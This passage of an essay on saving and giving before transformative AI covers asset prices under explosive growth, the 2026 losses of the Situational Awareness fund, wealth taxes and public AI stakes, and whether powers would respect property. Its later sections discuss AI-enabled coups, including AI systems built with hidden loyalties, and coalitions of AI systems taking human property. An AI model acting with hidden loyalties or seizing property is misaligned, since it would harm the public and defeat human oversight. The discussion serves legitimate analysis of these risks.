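After the initial drop, the price rises by 30% a year along with dividends and regains its old level in eight to nine years. Someone who holds throughout and reinvests her dividends recovers sooner. A share bought at 3 years' dividends pays out about 31% of its price each year, so her holding grows by 61% a year and is back to its original value in about five years. After that she is far ahead of where slow growth would have left her. The drop lowers what other people will pay for her dividends, which costs her little if she doesn't need to sell.

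A donor who had planned to spend during those first years would lose a great deal. Money saved for a crisis in the middle of the transition might be worth a tenth of its former value when the donor wanted it. Borrowing against the shares would be expensive at 61% interest. This donor would do better making short-term loans, which come due before rates have moved far, and then lending the money again at the higher rate.

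Whether shares would fall at all depends on γ. Substituting the Ramsey rule into the price formula gives r − g = δ + (γ − 1)g. When γ is above 1, faster growth lowers the price. When γ is 1, the two effects cancel, and the share sells for 100 years' dividends at any growth rate. When γ is below 1, faster growth raises the price. Chow and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.5, which would mean that faster growth raises share prices, although errors in measuring growth forecasts tend to push such estimates towards zero. They also cite a study of British mortgages that implies a γ of about 10. Economists often assume a γ above 1 in models of the wider economy, and typically one below 1 in models of asset prices.

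The example also assumes that existing companies' dividends grow as fast as the economy. They might grow faster if capital's share of income rises. But they could easily grow more slowly, because new companies that existing shareholders don't own may earn most of the profits.

### Bonds, homes, land and gold

Long bonds are the most exposed to a rise in interest rates because their payments are fixed. If the real interest rate rises from 2% to 5%, an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses 58% of its value. If the rate rises to 31% and stays there, the bond loses more than 99.9%. Linking the bond to inflation doesn't prevent these losses, because they come from the change in the real rate. The owner will still receive the promised sum in 30 years, but it will be tiny compared with what other savers have earned by then. A rise in rates also reduces the value of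 the debt on a long fixed-rate mortgage, which benefits the borrower.

AI might affect the value of a home's building very differently from the value of the land under it. Robots could make buildings cheap to put up, which would lower the price of existing ones, but the supply of land is harder to increase. Chow and colleagues write that if AI can replace labour but not land or raw materials, the value of land and raw materials could skyrocket. This assumes that production will continue to need them in roughly fixed amounts, which Chow and colleagues consider highly uncertain.

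Higher interest rates would hurt landowners too. If rents grew at the same rate as the economy, land would sell for about 3 years' rent at 30% growth under the earlier assumptions, the same multiple as a share. Rents would have to outgrow the economy for land to do better than that. Location also matters, since a site beside a power plant or a good port might gain value, while a flat near offices could lose its main advantage if nobody commuted to them.

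Gold pays no income. When lending earns 5% a year, an owner of gold gives up that 5%. If lending earned 31%, the price of gold would have to rise by nearly a third every year to match it. People might still want gold if they feared that banks and governments would fail, but they would have less reason to in a world that respects property. Demand would at least be rising for raw materials that builders of robots and data centres use, such as copper.

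### Listed companies and private AI firms

Chow and colleagues give several reasons to be careful about buying shares in AI companies as a way to share in the boom. If AI causes extinction, the shares will be worth nothing. If it goes well, a firm may have promised some of its profits away, or a government may take them. And the public may not be able to buy shares in the company that builds transformative AI.

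AI could also transform the economy and still leave shareholders in technology companies with little, if the companies spend more on it than they earn back. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend about twice that in 2026. The companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Those profits could fall short if, for instance, competition drove down the price of computing.

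Private firms have been among the most profitable AI investments so far, but the gains have gone mostly to richer investors, the group Trammell and Patel expect to pull ahead. An ordinary saver with an index fund gets no direct share in such a company until it goes public, when much of its growth may be over. Private stakes are also hard to sell quickly, so they suit donors who can wait.

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) gives a reason listed AI shares might be expensive even if investors think a dramatic boom is unlikely. In his model, AI may reduce how much ordinary investors can consume, and they can't buy the private AI capital that would gain most. They buy listed AI shares as insurance, and are willing to pay a high price because the shares would do well in a future where these investors would otherwise be poor.

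Insurance normally costs more than it pays back on average, but a worker who fears losing her wages may reasonably accept that cost. For a donor, the case for using AI shares as insurance depends on u, the good that a later dollar does. If u would be high in a boom, the shares are a useful hedge. If u would be low, they pay out when he has least use for the money, and he would want to own fewer of them than other investors do.

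### How much risk a saver can afford

Even a donor who is confident about an asset has to decide how much of it to buy. One answer is the Kelly rule, which Trammell and Patel expect the richest savers of the future to have followed. The rule is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes halving your wealth exactly as bad as doubling it is good, and losing everything infinitely bad.

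For an investment that an owner can adjust continuously, the rule has a simple form:

**f = m / s²**

Here f is the value of the investment divided by the owner's own money, m is the investment's average yearly return above the interest rate, and s is its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly return. An f of 1 means the owner has invested all her money and borrowed nothing, while an f of 4 means she has borrowed $3 for each dollar of her own.

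A portfolio of AI shares with an unusually high m of 50% and an s of 60% would have a Kelly amount of 0.5 / 0.36, or about 1.4. The table compares her result after one year, if she keeps f constant, with leaving the same money to earn interest.

| f | Average outcome | Typical (median) outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 times | 1.38 times |
| 1.4 | 2.0 times | 1.42 times |
| 2.8 | 4.1 times | 0.99 times |
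| 4 | 7.4 times | 0.41 times |

More borrowing always raises the average result, because a few very lucky investors make enormous gains. But the typical result gets worse beyond the Kelly amount, and at twice that amount it is about the same as leaving the money on deposit. At f = 4 the investor will usually lose more than half her money, even though she is right that the shares beat interest by a wide margin. That much borrowing would match the Kelly amount only if m were 144% a year.

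An altruist might accept more risk than the rule recommends. If thousands of donors fund the same cause and their investments rise and fall independently, the cause receives close to the average. But donors who all hold AI shares would win or lose together. The rule also assumes that the investor knows m and s, and if she is overconfident about either, she will borrow too much.

### The collapse at Situational Awareness

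A hedge fund ran something close to this experiment in 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became well known in 2024 for *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting very rapid AI progress, and then started a fund with the same name. In March 2026 the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and Fortune (2026) described the portfolio as a bet that electricity and computing capacity would be the real bottlenecks.

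The fund reported a 439% return for the first half of the year. According to The Decoder, CNBC reported that the fund had only eight employees and that its assets peaked at $45 billion. The Wall Street Journal's first account of the collapse put the amount it had amassed at well over $20 billion. *“AI股神”崩盘记*, 赵's Chinese summary of the Journal's later reconstruction, reports that the fund had borrowed about $3 or more for each dollar of its own capital. At the end of June, it had more than half of its disclosed holdings in two memory-chip makers, Sandisk and Micron.

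Borrowing like this leaves very little room for prices to fall. Suppose an investor has $1, borrows $3 and buys $4 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $3.20 and she still owes $3, so she has lost 80% of her money. Her lenders now have only 20 cents of protection and will demand more cash, which is known as a margin call. If she can't provide it, she has to sell. If she could keep the shares, a 25% rise would return her to where she started. But if she has to sell and then reinvests her remaining 20 cents without borrowing, the same rise would leave her with only 25 cents.

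In July AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about heavy spending and higher borrowing costs. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reported on 30 July that the fund, facing margin calls, had sold most of its listed shares to Ken Griffin's investment firm, Citadel. Citadel bought only the part that the fund had financed with borrowed money. The fund had also been looking for a buyer for its stake in Anthropic at a few hours' notice, which is a very weak position for selling a stake in a private company.

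The shares rebounded by between 15% and 29% on the day news of the sale came out, according to *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) reports that Citadel later closed the positions at a profit. Someone who owned the same shares without debt would have had an alarming month, but nobody could have forced her to sell at the bottom.

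Aschenbrenner gave his investors the results in a letter dated 24 November. The Journal reported a loss of 65% after fees for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September, and the July loss alone was 67%, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. By these figures, a dollar invested in January had become $5.39 by the end of June and about $1.89 by the end of September. An investor who joined at the start of July had 35 cents left of each dollar and would need a gain of 186% to break even. The fund recovered only about 6% over August and September combined, having already sold most of its listed shares.

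The fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling (betting on falling prices). Aschenbrenner is hiring a chief risk officer and wrote, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." He expects to short again one day and may borrow again, though less than before.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuing companies, judged in August that the mistake was letting conviction make the positions too large, not betting on AI. The rebound supports his criticism of the borrowing. It is much weaker evidence about the forecast, since a good month for chip makers can't show whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028. The 439% gain is also weak evidence, because borrowing magnified both the gain and the loss.

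### Which assets the fund now expects to fail

In the November letter, Aschenbrenner expects full superintelligence in 2028 and thinks 80% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, will lose most of their value. Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, put the total wealth at risk under the letter's predictions at as much as $500 trillion.

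He expects long-term bonds to become almost worthless, as the Ramsey rule would predict but Maresca's later model would not. He expects the same of gold if AI makes it possible to mine asteroids in the early 2030s. That would require a whole space industry to appear within a few years, and rising interest rates could hurt gold long before then. He thinks homes would lose value because robots could build anything anywhere, including pleasant places to live far from today's cities. Even Nvidia, whose chips have powered most of the boom, would in his view last no more than a few years in its current form once AI began improving itself.

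The fund has instead concentrated on Anthropic, memory chips and computing capacity rented at current market prices. It first invested in Anthropic in early 2025, and the stake had since gained about 14.8 times its value, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $81 billion between early 2025 and October 2026. Aschenbrenner predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI together will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Professional investors expected between $120 billion and $200 billion for Anthropic alone, so this part of the forecast will be easy to check. He also admits that the curve behind his prediction of automated research at Anthropic is assumed, not fitted to data.

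Elon Musk replied that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots, but that timing matters enormously for an investor because the path is so volatile. By 虎嗅网's account, Aschenbrenner's fund favoured Nvidia first, then power companies, then memory chips, and in 2026 the AI laboratories. A donor who leaves money with trustees for fifty years can't expect them to make each of those changes in time. A broad fund that buys new companies as they list would include the later winners, but it would miss any rise in their value while they were private.

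## Would governments, or whoever holds power, let owners keep their wealth?

Even if savers' wealth keeps a high market value, someone in power can take it. An elected government might do this through taxes or by claiming shares in AI companies, while a ruler who no longer answers to voters might do it by decree.

Most takings would be partial. The formula can account for this if p is the fraction of a claim that its owner can expect to keep. Suppose a donor sees a 75% chance of keeping all her AI shares, a 20% chance of losing half of them to a new law, and a 5% chance of losing everything. Then p is 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.85.

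### Easier to justify, harder to collect

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to become extreme after full automation unless governments redistribute on a large scale, which they think would be easier to justify than it is now. High taxes today can discourage people from working hard or starting companies, but they would not have this effect once machines do the work. People also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so a government could tax it heavily without seeming to threaten personal rights in general.

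Scott Alexander reaches a similar view in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten), his reply to L Rudolf L's essay. He finds government intervention "pretty likely". Voters who tolerate billionaires while the economy needs entrepreneurs might be less generous towards immortal billionaires who contribute nothing. He also lists other ways today's fortunes might not last. AI might kill everyone, or rule so benevolently that ownership stopped mattering. Owners might divide their money among thousands of children, or goods might become so plentiful that there was little left to buy.

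A tax could gradually shrink owners' share of world wealth. Alexander points out that it only has to push the return on wealth below the growth rate. Suppose capital returns 50% a year, total wealth grows by 40%, and the tax takes 15% of a fund's value each year. The fund still grows by 35% a year, but its share of world wealth halves in about nineteen years, even as the fund itself grows about 300-fold. A donor could then buy far more medicine than before but would have lost half their influence.

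In *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi expects "massive wealth redistribution" if voters keep real control, possibly including confiscation of the largest fortunes. He also suspects that public appetite for a generous welfare state has been shrinking lately. These are all guesses about how voters would feel in conditions no one has experienced.

Taxes on capital can be hard to collect, because owners can move capital abroad much more easily than workers can move themselves. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. She leaves her existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital returns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade. At 100% a year, this takes a year at most.

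Faster depreciation would speed this up. Capital is traditionally assumed to lose 5% to 10% of its value a year. Albrecht suggested 30% for AI hardware, which would then lose half its value in two years if the owner didn't replace it. Robot factories would also need no local workforce, so owners could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

Governments can pressure tax havens today because havens have small economies. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that hid American clients. After full automation, a haven that attracted most of the world's capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Those countries could still tax land and other natural resources, which owners can't move abroad, but Trammell and Patel point out that such taxes can raise no more than the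 small share of world income that natural resources earn.

Zvi is less worried about capital flight, at least on Earth. He thinks the major powers could impose capital controls and force smaller countries to cooperate. That seems right if the major powers agree with one another, but each would gain by taxing less than the others and attracting their investors.

This rivalry partly protects a patient donor, since governments competing for capital have a reason to treat it well. The protection is weaker if she owns shares in companies that one country dominates, because moving abroad would not move the companies' data centres and head offices.

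### What a tax or a spending rule would do to a fund that waits

Trammell and Patel's main proposal, taken from Piketty, is that governments tax capital heavily, at rates that rise with wealth, and coordinate so that owners can't hide it. They admit that the tax would do more damage than it would today, because it discourages saving, and saving would drive growth directly. They would accept this because they see almost no other way to keep ownership, and the power that comes with it, widely spread.

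A yearly tax on capital takes more from a donor the longer she waits to spend. At 7% a year, one dollar grows to about $29 in fifty years. If the government takes 2% of the fund's value each year, leaving 5% growth, the dollar grows to about $11. A flat tax on spending, if its rate never changed, would take the same fraction whenever she spent the money, so it would give her no reason to hurry.

Tax rates may not stay the same, however. On his podcast, Patel raised the worry that a 0.5% wealth tax would creep upwards, as the American income tax did after starting low. Someone who plans to spend in three years can mostly ignore this risk, but it matters to trustees who plan to wait fifty.

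Tax rates that rise with wealth would create a problem for charities. A $10 billion fund for malaria patients legally has one owner, but its millions of beneficiaries are not rich. If the law treated the fund as a single fortune, the fund would pay a billionaire's rate. An exemption would solve this, but it would also encourage billionaires to move their money into foundations they control, which might lead legislators to narrow the exemption.

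Inheritance taxes would burden foundations less, because foundations don't die. Trammell and Patel particularly favor these taxes because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves, and around half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Taxing inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than taxing people while they are alive.

They also suggest extending to individuals the kind of rule that requires American foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year. This would stop the most determined savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. If the state confiscated whatever people were required to spend but didn't, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above the limit.

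A strict payout rule would take away a charitable fund's right to wait, but the fund could still choose what to spend its money on. Suppose a $1 billion fund earns 50% a year. Under the 5% rule, it could grow by 45% a year and have about $41 billion after ten years. If legislators raised the minimum to 40%, it would grow by only 10% a year and have $2.6 billion after ten years, having given away about $6.4 billion. That would be nearly as bad as confiscation for a donor who was waiting for a crisis in year ten, but it might be a good outcome for one who mostly wanted to help poor people.

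The spending rule would be hard to write. Zvi asks what would count as spending, and expects owners to waste enormous resources just to comply. Trammell and Patel expect people to "spend" on things that are nearly investments, such as research. A charity could do this in good faith. Cotton-Barratt argued that grants for training or research can bring a cause more people and money later, so a patient foundation might meet its quota with such grants while still preparing for the future.

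### Who would get control of the machines

Some forms of redistribution would leave owners with much less control than others. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give ordinary citizens. They leave aside how a government would raise the money, so the last column of this table, which shows what owners would have to give up, is inferred from the design of each proposal.

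| Proposal | What citizens would get | What existing owners would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic giving | Gifts, and no control | Whatever they choose to give |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash, and a vote on who taxes and regulates firms | Tax payments each year |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends, with the state voting the shares | Shares, or the taxes that pay for them |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, usually with votes and dividends | Shares, or the taxes that pay for them |
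| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can direct, shut down or destroy | Machines, or the taxes that pay for them |

Of these options, only philanthropic giving leaves the decision to owners. It would last only as long as rich people kept expecting one another to contribute, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. A basic income could be expensive for owners, but if the government funds it by taxing income or spending, it needn't take the shares they already hold.

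The other three proposals need a large stock of capital at the start. If the state bought shares on the market, a charitable fund would receive the going price for any shares it sold, but if the state took them directly, the fund would receive nothing. Trammell told Patel that a broad tax, with the proceeds spent on shares, would probably be best, and hoped that no populist scheme would instead "expropriate some particular company that everyone happens to know about". Someone whose savings are mostly in one famous company could lose far more from such a scheme than from a broad tax.

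Imas preferred giving people shares to paying them a basic income because people who can't earn a wage and live on government cheques depend on whoever is in office for their income, whereas shareholders have property rights. His argument is weaker if courts stop being independent, since a ruler who can cancel the cheques may be able to cancel the shares too. Choosing which shares to hand out is also hard, because today's leading AI company might fail and a little-known robotics firm might take its place.

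### Public stakes and a wealth tax in 2026

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would make AI companies issue new shares to the government until it owned half of each company. Someone who owned 2% of a company beforehand would own 1% afterwards and receive no payment. The government would get half of every class of shares, including any with special voting rights, and would receive matching shares whenever the company later issued more.

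The bill covers firms with over $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots or AI models above a certain size. The tax has no exemption for charitable shareholders. Companies would also find it hard to escape the tax by moving abroad, because the government would treat many of those that moved as American if their old shareholders still owned most of the company or their managers stayed in the United States.

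If the government took half of a company's shares, existing shareholders might lose more than half their money. The government's directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it, so buyers would presumably pay less for a share. But public ownership might make voters less inclined to take the remaining half.

Fortune (2026) reported Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American about $1,000 a year. Nobody outside the United States would receive these payments. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would become even more valuable than it is today, but they call the hope for it utopian. A donor saving to help poor people in other countries might therefore lose half her AI shares without any benefit to them.

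Holding an index fund would reduce the loss but not prevent it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), eight large technology companies with major AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500. The bill would make such companies split off their AI operations and would tax only those operations. The Congressional Research Service also expects that companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

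Public ownership of AI firms has some support outside the left. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI Companies* (2026) described interest from both President Trump and Sanders, although the White House had released no details by July. Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI's proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" and a similar one from Anthropic, but those proposals don't commit either company to giving up half its shares.

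The American government already takes stakes in companies by agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 announced deals, including one that gave the government 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for money left over from a subsidy programme. The Intel deal shows that the government is willing to be a large shareholder, but it is poor evidence that the government would take shares without paying, because Intel got money for them.

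In November, California voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have charged the state's billionaires a one-time tax of 5% of their net worth, mostly to pay for health care. The vote was 52.9% against and 47.1% in favour, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Much of the billionaires' wealth came from technology companies, though the measure's supporters did not base their case on AI.

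Opponents of Prop 40, California's proposed billionaire tax, raised about ten times as much money as supporters. Their main committee collected more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. That total was about 0.3% of the roughly $100 billion that the union behind the measure hoped the tax would bring in. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that the union plans to try again in 2028.

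The drafters tried to stop people from leaving to avoid the tax by applying it to anyone who lived in California at the start of 2026, ten months before the vote. The California Budget & Policy Center thought opponents would probably challenge this rule in court. A donor facing a similar tax may not have time to leave once it looks likely to pass.

The result is evidence that rich people can defeat a modest wealth tax in a state where both sides campaign freely. But it comes from an economy that still depends on human work. The Congressional Research Service had found no sign by July 2026 that AI had widely disrupted the labour market. Voters might choose differently if most of them had lost their wages, and 47% already favoured the tax.

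### When rulers no longer need workers

So far voters have been the main threat to a saver's property, but their power also protects it, since elections and independent courts make it hard for a ruler to rob people at will. L Rudolf L feared that states would lose interest in their citizens once AI could do the work and fight the wars. A related worry is that democracy would then fail. Trammell and Patel trace this worry to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, and credit the researcher Ben Garfinkel with extending it to AI.

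Nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the past five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred or so. Acemoglu and Robinson link its spread to industry. The old landowning elites had good reason to fear giving peasants the vote, because peasants could easily divide the land among themselves. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner benefits when taxes pay for schools, so industrial elites had less to lose from democracy. Refusing it was also riskier for them, because workers had gathered in cities and could strike.

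Full automation would reverse much of this, and machines could also put down protests. Voters who lived on welfare payments would have strong reason to demand a large share of the owners' wealth, which would give owners a stronger motive to keep them from voting.

Researchers find a clear link between industry and democracy when they compare countries. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation for the link is a theory, however, and it leaves many cases unexplained, partly because it includes little about culture. The forecast for AI assumes that their explanation is right and that nothing else would sustain democracy.

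Trammell and Ho find the forecast too fatalistic. Every developed country already gives a lot of money to groups whose labour employers value little, such as the disabled and especially the elderly. This is good evidence that people can keep receiving support without being economically useful. It is weaker evidence about a world where nobody is, because pensioners today have votes, savings and working children who expect to grow old themselves.

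### Taking power with AI

Democracy could also end suddenly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and two co-authors argued in 2025 that AI could allow a very small group to carry out a coup. Today, anyone who wants to seize a state needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove that obstacle.

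Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways one person or a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could fill the army and government with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the state later adopts. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade or break into computers far better than their opponents could.

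In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tentatively proposes that people who worry about permanent inequality spend less effort on a wealth tax now and more on keeping the future government democratic. He suggests that the White House could ask AI companies to make their systems obey the government over the company when the two conflict. This would make it harder for a company to seize power, but by Davidson's argument it could make it easier for a president to stay in office illegally, unless the systems also refused unlawful orders.

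Someone who took power in this way might leave property alone. It would cost little to honour the claims of small savers, and rich supporters might insist on it. But rulers have usually also protected owners because they needed people to keep investing, and a ruler whose robots can build more robots doesn't need anyone else's money. Owners would then keep their wealth only as long as they stayed in the ruler's favour.

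Zvi guesses that most small groups in this position would share some of the wealth but keep control and allow extreme inequality. He offers no data for this, and it is hard to see what data there could be. Past dictators varied widely in how they treated owners, and all of them still needed some people to work for them.

### Can political power rest on something other than work?

Trammell and Patel reply that people can have political power either because others need them for production or because they could do enough damage that nobody can safely ignore them. AI might spread the ability to do damage even as it made human work unnecessary. They want citizens to have enough leverage to get a say in the laws, but not enough to bring down the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to come from hard work on farms. When people took desk jobs, they started going to the gym to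 stay fit rather than returning to the fields.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on their essay that threats of violence mostly endanger other people, and endanger a state less and less as machines take over its work. If the threats did frighten a government, it would have a reason to keep its population small and closely watched, so they would be unlikely to give citizens more power. AI could also help the police find dissenters before they organised.

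Kulveit thinks human control of the state depends on several things besides the economy. People staff the offices and do the thinking, make up the police and the army, can revolt, and vote. He expects AI to weaken the first three around the time it replaces labour, which would leave elections with little to back them up. He also doubts that people would still own most of the capital by then, because AI systems might own it instead.

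He seems to be right that a general capacity for destruction is a poor foundation for democracy, but his objection leaves room for some other kinds of leverage. Trammell and Ho propose kill switches that would let each citizen turn off certain machines, much as workers can now withdraw their labour. A citizen with such a switch could resist without threatening anyone's life. They recognise immense risks in doing this badly, because the switches would expose important equipment to mistakes and sabotage.

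Citizens would have to demand the switches while the government still needed their work and votes, because afterward it would have little reason to agree.

### Would charitable funds do better than private fortunes?

In a democracy, charities have some advantages. Many countries tax them lightly, and a tax on personal fortunes such as Proposition 40 would presumably not have reached money a billionaire had already given away. Legislators might also hesitate to take money meant for the sick or the poor. A donor who expects new wealth taxes therefore has a reason to move her savings into a foundation early, although she then has to follow the foundation's spending rules and can't take the money back.

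These advantages might shrink if foundations came to own a larger share of the world's wealth, as Trammell and Patel expect. Voters could easily resent a fund that owned a noticeable part of the economy and kept delaying its giving, and legislators could respond simply by raising the 5% minimum payout. A fund meant to help foreigners, animals or future generations may also have few defenders, because its beneficiaries can't vote for the legislators who decide what happens to it.

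Sanders's bill would treat charitable and private shareholders alike, but it could hurt charities more, because a donor who made her money at an AI company may have nearly all her savings in its shares.

Without democracy, a charity's independence could be its biggest problem. A ruler might tolerate a rich man who only wants a comfortable life, but a foundation with billions to spend on changing policy or protecting human rights looks more like a rival. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their land, although donors had given much of it for prayer and helping the poor. By contrast, Franklin's gifts to Boston and Philadelphia lasted two centuries under governments that respected his will. A fund for something the regime also wanted, such as curing a disease, would probably be safer, but the regime might have paid for the cure anyway.

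## Would powerful AI systems respect human property?

If AI systems come to run the economy, the courts and the police, they could take a saver's wealth, just as voters, legislators or dictators might. Trammell and Patel's forecast that today's owners will hold most of the world's wealth assumes that AI systems won't take it.

### What the forecast leaves unsaid

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, was baffled that anyone would treat property rights as laws of physics. He compared asserting a legal claim against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on a card and holding it up to the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added that ownership has not held up through past changes of this size.

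Zvi quotes both of them in his response to Trammell and Patel, and lists four things he thinks the forecast assumes without saying so:

- The world goes on supporting human life, and people thrive in it.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans control their own decisions and invest sensibly, even though AI systems can outthink them.
- Everyone respects private property indefinitely, however much one person owns.

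Zvi agrees that the most patient investors would end up owning galaxies if all of these assumptions held, but he doesn't see why they would. The second assumption could fail without any theft if AIs were allowed to own capital and invested it better than people do. Yudkowsky and Habryka dispute the fourth.

A share certificate does nothing by itself. It has value because the company will pay the dividend, or because a judge will order it to and the police will enforce the order. If AI systems do all these jobs, the owner depends on their willingness to keep doing them. That doesn't mean they would refuse. Plenty of people and organisations could rob someone weaker today and don't, partly for selfish reasons.

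### Hanson's retirement abroad

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument in 2009, after attending a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important for future robots to have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he replied that someone choosing a country to retire in would look for low prices, familiar people and safety from theft, and wouldn't much care how the locals answered surveys about their values. He argued that once robots are far more capable than people, everyone will be in the retiree's position, with little to sell and an income from what they already own. They will need robots to obey the law, ideally the same law that keeps the peace among the robots.

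Several readers expected the robots to exterminate us anyway. Hanson replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, quoting an essay he wrote in 1994. Short people could coordinate to kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be killed next week, and nobody knows where the killing would stop. Workers could also kill retirees, but that would make it easier to kill another group, and everyone would have to worry about being next. Hanson thought robots would have no more reason to kill us than we have to kill retirees, as long as they stayed well integrated into society and gained power gradually, peacefully and legally.

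Retirees are a comforting comparison, perhaps too comforting. Most workers expect to retire one day, while no AI expects to become human.

### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Assadi treats property as a focal point in a coordination game, where each player's best move depends on what the others do. A focal point is the choice that everyone expects everyone else to make. For example, drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect other drivers to do the same, whether or not they like each other.

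Suppose many AIs own shares, computing power or money. Each wants the others to respect its property, and they will as long as they all expect property rights to hold. If a coalition of AIs robs humans, every member learns that a strong enough group can take anyone's property, and has to wonder whether the next coalition will exclude it and take its own. Even an AI that nobody robs would be worse off, because others would work and invest less, leaving less to buy.

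Each AI therefore has to weigh its share of the stolen wealth against the added risk to what it already owns. An AI that owns 100 units of wealth and would gain 10 from robbing humans profits on average only if the robbery adds less than about a 9% chance of later losing everything. If its share were 100, it would profit at any added risk below 50%. So humans are safer when they own little compared with the AIs. If Trammell and Patel are right that today's owners will hold nearly everything, AIs could gain an enormous amount by robbing them.

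None of this requires AIs to care about people, need their work or fear fighting them. It would protect people who live entirely on what they own, and a fund waiting to give its money away is in much the same position.

This requires AIs to have something to lose, so Assadi proposes giving them wages and property. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them, and it might get more that way than by risking a revolt. He also expects this to improve alignment, meaning how well an AI's goals match what people intend. A company would recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to hand over their wages, so it would try harder to build AIs that wanted to. That gives the company a reason to make its AIs generous towards the company, but not obviously towards everyone else.

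### Alaska and War Communism

Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and would easily win a civil war. They don't, he says, partly because Americans care about Alaskans but mostly because taking everything from one state would destroy trust in property everywhere.

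Alaska shows that a weak group can live safely beside a much stronger one. The reason is less clear, because Alaskans also vote, have relatives in other states, and hold only a tiny part of the country's wealth. The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks whether what keeps law stable today would work on any kind of agent or depends on human traits such as empathy and conformism. If it depends on empathy, Alaska is weak evidence about how AI systems would behave.

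Assadi doubts that respect for property comes naturally to humans. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherers make successful hunters give away their meat, using ridicule, ostracism and occasionally murder. Modern societies tolerate far more inequality, and Assadi explains this by the logic of coordination. His explanation is reasonable, but the hunter-gatherer evidence also shows that people lived for a very long time without protecting large fortunes.

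He uses War Communism as an example of what happens when property rights are abolished. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, though two wars had already done much of the damage, and within a few years Lenin backed down. A larger problem with the comparison is that the Bolsheviks attacked nearly everyone's property, whereas AIs could take property only from humans and leave their own alone.

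### What conquerors took

Conquest is closer to what the sceptics fear, but Assadi argues that conquerors have usually taken less than people suppose. Neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized everything, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands through British rule, until 1948. This is only mildly reassuring for savers, because a conqueror who doesn't take everything can still take nearly all of it.

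American Indians lost much more. Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy of encouraging modern farming, so that tribes would need less land, with Andrew Jackson's policy of forcing the Cherokees and others off land that federal treaties had promised them. He thinks Jackson's choice was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and costly wars followed. He may be right, but settlers kept the land, and taking it did not make them fear losing their own farms.

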